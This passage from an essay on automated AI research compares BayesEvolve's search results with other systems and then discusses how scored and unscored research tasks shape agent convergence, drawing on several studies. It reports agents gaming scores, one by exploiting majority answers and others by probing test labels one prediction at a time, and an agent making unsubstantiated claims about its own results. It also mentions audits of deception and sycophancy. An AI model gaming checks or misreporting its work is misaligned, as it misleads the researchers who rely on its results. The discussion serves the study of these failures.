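A team that never narrows its search wastes effort on approaches it has good reason to drop. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *BayesEvolve*, looked at how variety changed during a search for the lowest point of five mathematical functions, each with five variables. A language model proposed candidates, and each system could evaluate 100 of them. BayesEvolve fits a statistical model to the results so far and scores each candidate much as the Bayesian agents in the desert game did, with a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus shrinks as

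β_t = β_0 √(n_0 / t)

where t is the number of evaluations so far and n_0 is the number of random ones at the start. With six at the start, the bonus falls to about a quarter of its initial size by the hundredth.

| System | Remaining error after 100 evaluations |
|---|---|
| Language model with no memory | 0.629 |
| Language model shown the best results so far | 0.473 |
| Language model shown a summary of recent trials | 0.425 |
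| Conventional Bayesian search | 0.229 |
| BayesEvolve | 0.195 |

BayesEvolve had the lowest error, and its candidates became more alike late in the run. The model with no memory and the conventional search both produced varied candidates to the end and had higher error, although the difference between the conventional search and BayesEvolve could be chance. The average error of the model with no memory was the same after 100 evaluations as after 25.

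This fits the idea of transient diversity, but the shrinking bonus contributed little. In a separate comparison, a version with no bonus finished at 0.177 and the full version at 0.174, which is no real difference. Most of the benefit came from a good estimate of which candidates were worth trying. The tests also involved one searcher solving smooth numerical problems, which is very different from a research team choosing between theories.

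### Research without a fixed score

A program can score every task in these studies, usually within minutes or hours, so crowding is easy to reverse. The agents working on jailbreaks switched to preference optimization when they saw that it scored higher. A team studying the causes of Parkinson's disease would have no such score. One of its agents would have to notice that the protein studies were explaining less than expected, and the others would have to agree.

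*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that automated research on tasks that are hard to check will contain systematic errors that nobody detects. One reason it gives is that shared weights, data and training may make AI outputs more correlated than human ones. The paper also points out that if agents learn to satisfy human reviewers, the remaining mistakes will be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. In a small example from SwarmResearch, an agent reported that a new sampling rule had sped up text generation and explained why, but the researchers found its claims unsubstantiated when they gathered more data.

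The evidence so far suggests that agents tend to converge on similar ideas even without a leader to chase. Claude's pool of ideas was skewed before there were any scores, and the groups that wrote research proposals kept returning to a few themes although they had no score to pursue. Without scores, agents have one less reason to converge, but they still share the same priors.

Scored tasks may also understate the value of variety, because the score is rarely the real goal. Chen and colleagues had one team improve a model's resistance to hidden instructions on a single benchmark. The team's best method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark, but on two similar benchmarks the team hadn't used, it closed 2 percent of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other. Chen and colleagues also audited some methods by having another model hold adversarial conversations with the trained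 models. On deception, a method from the middle of the leaderboard did as well in the audit as the top-scoring method.

The clearest case is a test in which they rejected any proposal that a judge model found unsurprising. This made the winning methods much more novel than the human researchers' ideas. On sycophancy, the novel method beat the usual one on the benchmarks but did worse in the audit. On power seeking, the two tied on the benchmarks, but the novel one was far safer in the audit. With only one run for each problem, this doesn't establish that novelty helps, but anyone who looked only at the benchmark scores would have drawn the wrong conclusion both times. When scores are an imperfect guide, it helps to have several methods that work for different reasons, and a team that has converged on one family of methods can't supply them.

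Agents can also exploit a score in ways that their designers don't foresee. In the April study, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak model. Others worked out the correct labels for individual test questions by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers could disqualify these results because they knew what a legitimate solution looked like, but in open-ended research they often wouldn't know.

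Anthropic says most alignment problems are not as neat as this one, but it hopes better weak-to-strong methods will eventually let it train models to judge less clear-cut questions, such as whether a research project is well planned. Some open-ended work could then be scored. But the same judge would score every copy, so if it undervalued some kind of work, the whole population would stop doing that work at once.

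A laboratory could test the open-ended case more directly by giving several teams a question whose answer other scientists have found but not yet published. The teams would receive no score while they worked. Some would have assigned directions, some a forum, some both, and some neither. At the end, the laboratory would grade each team's conclusions and check whether the team had ever pursued the right explanation.
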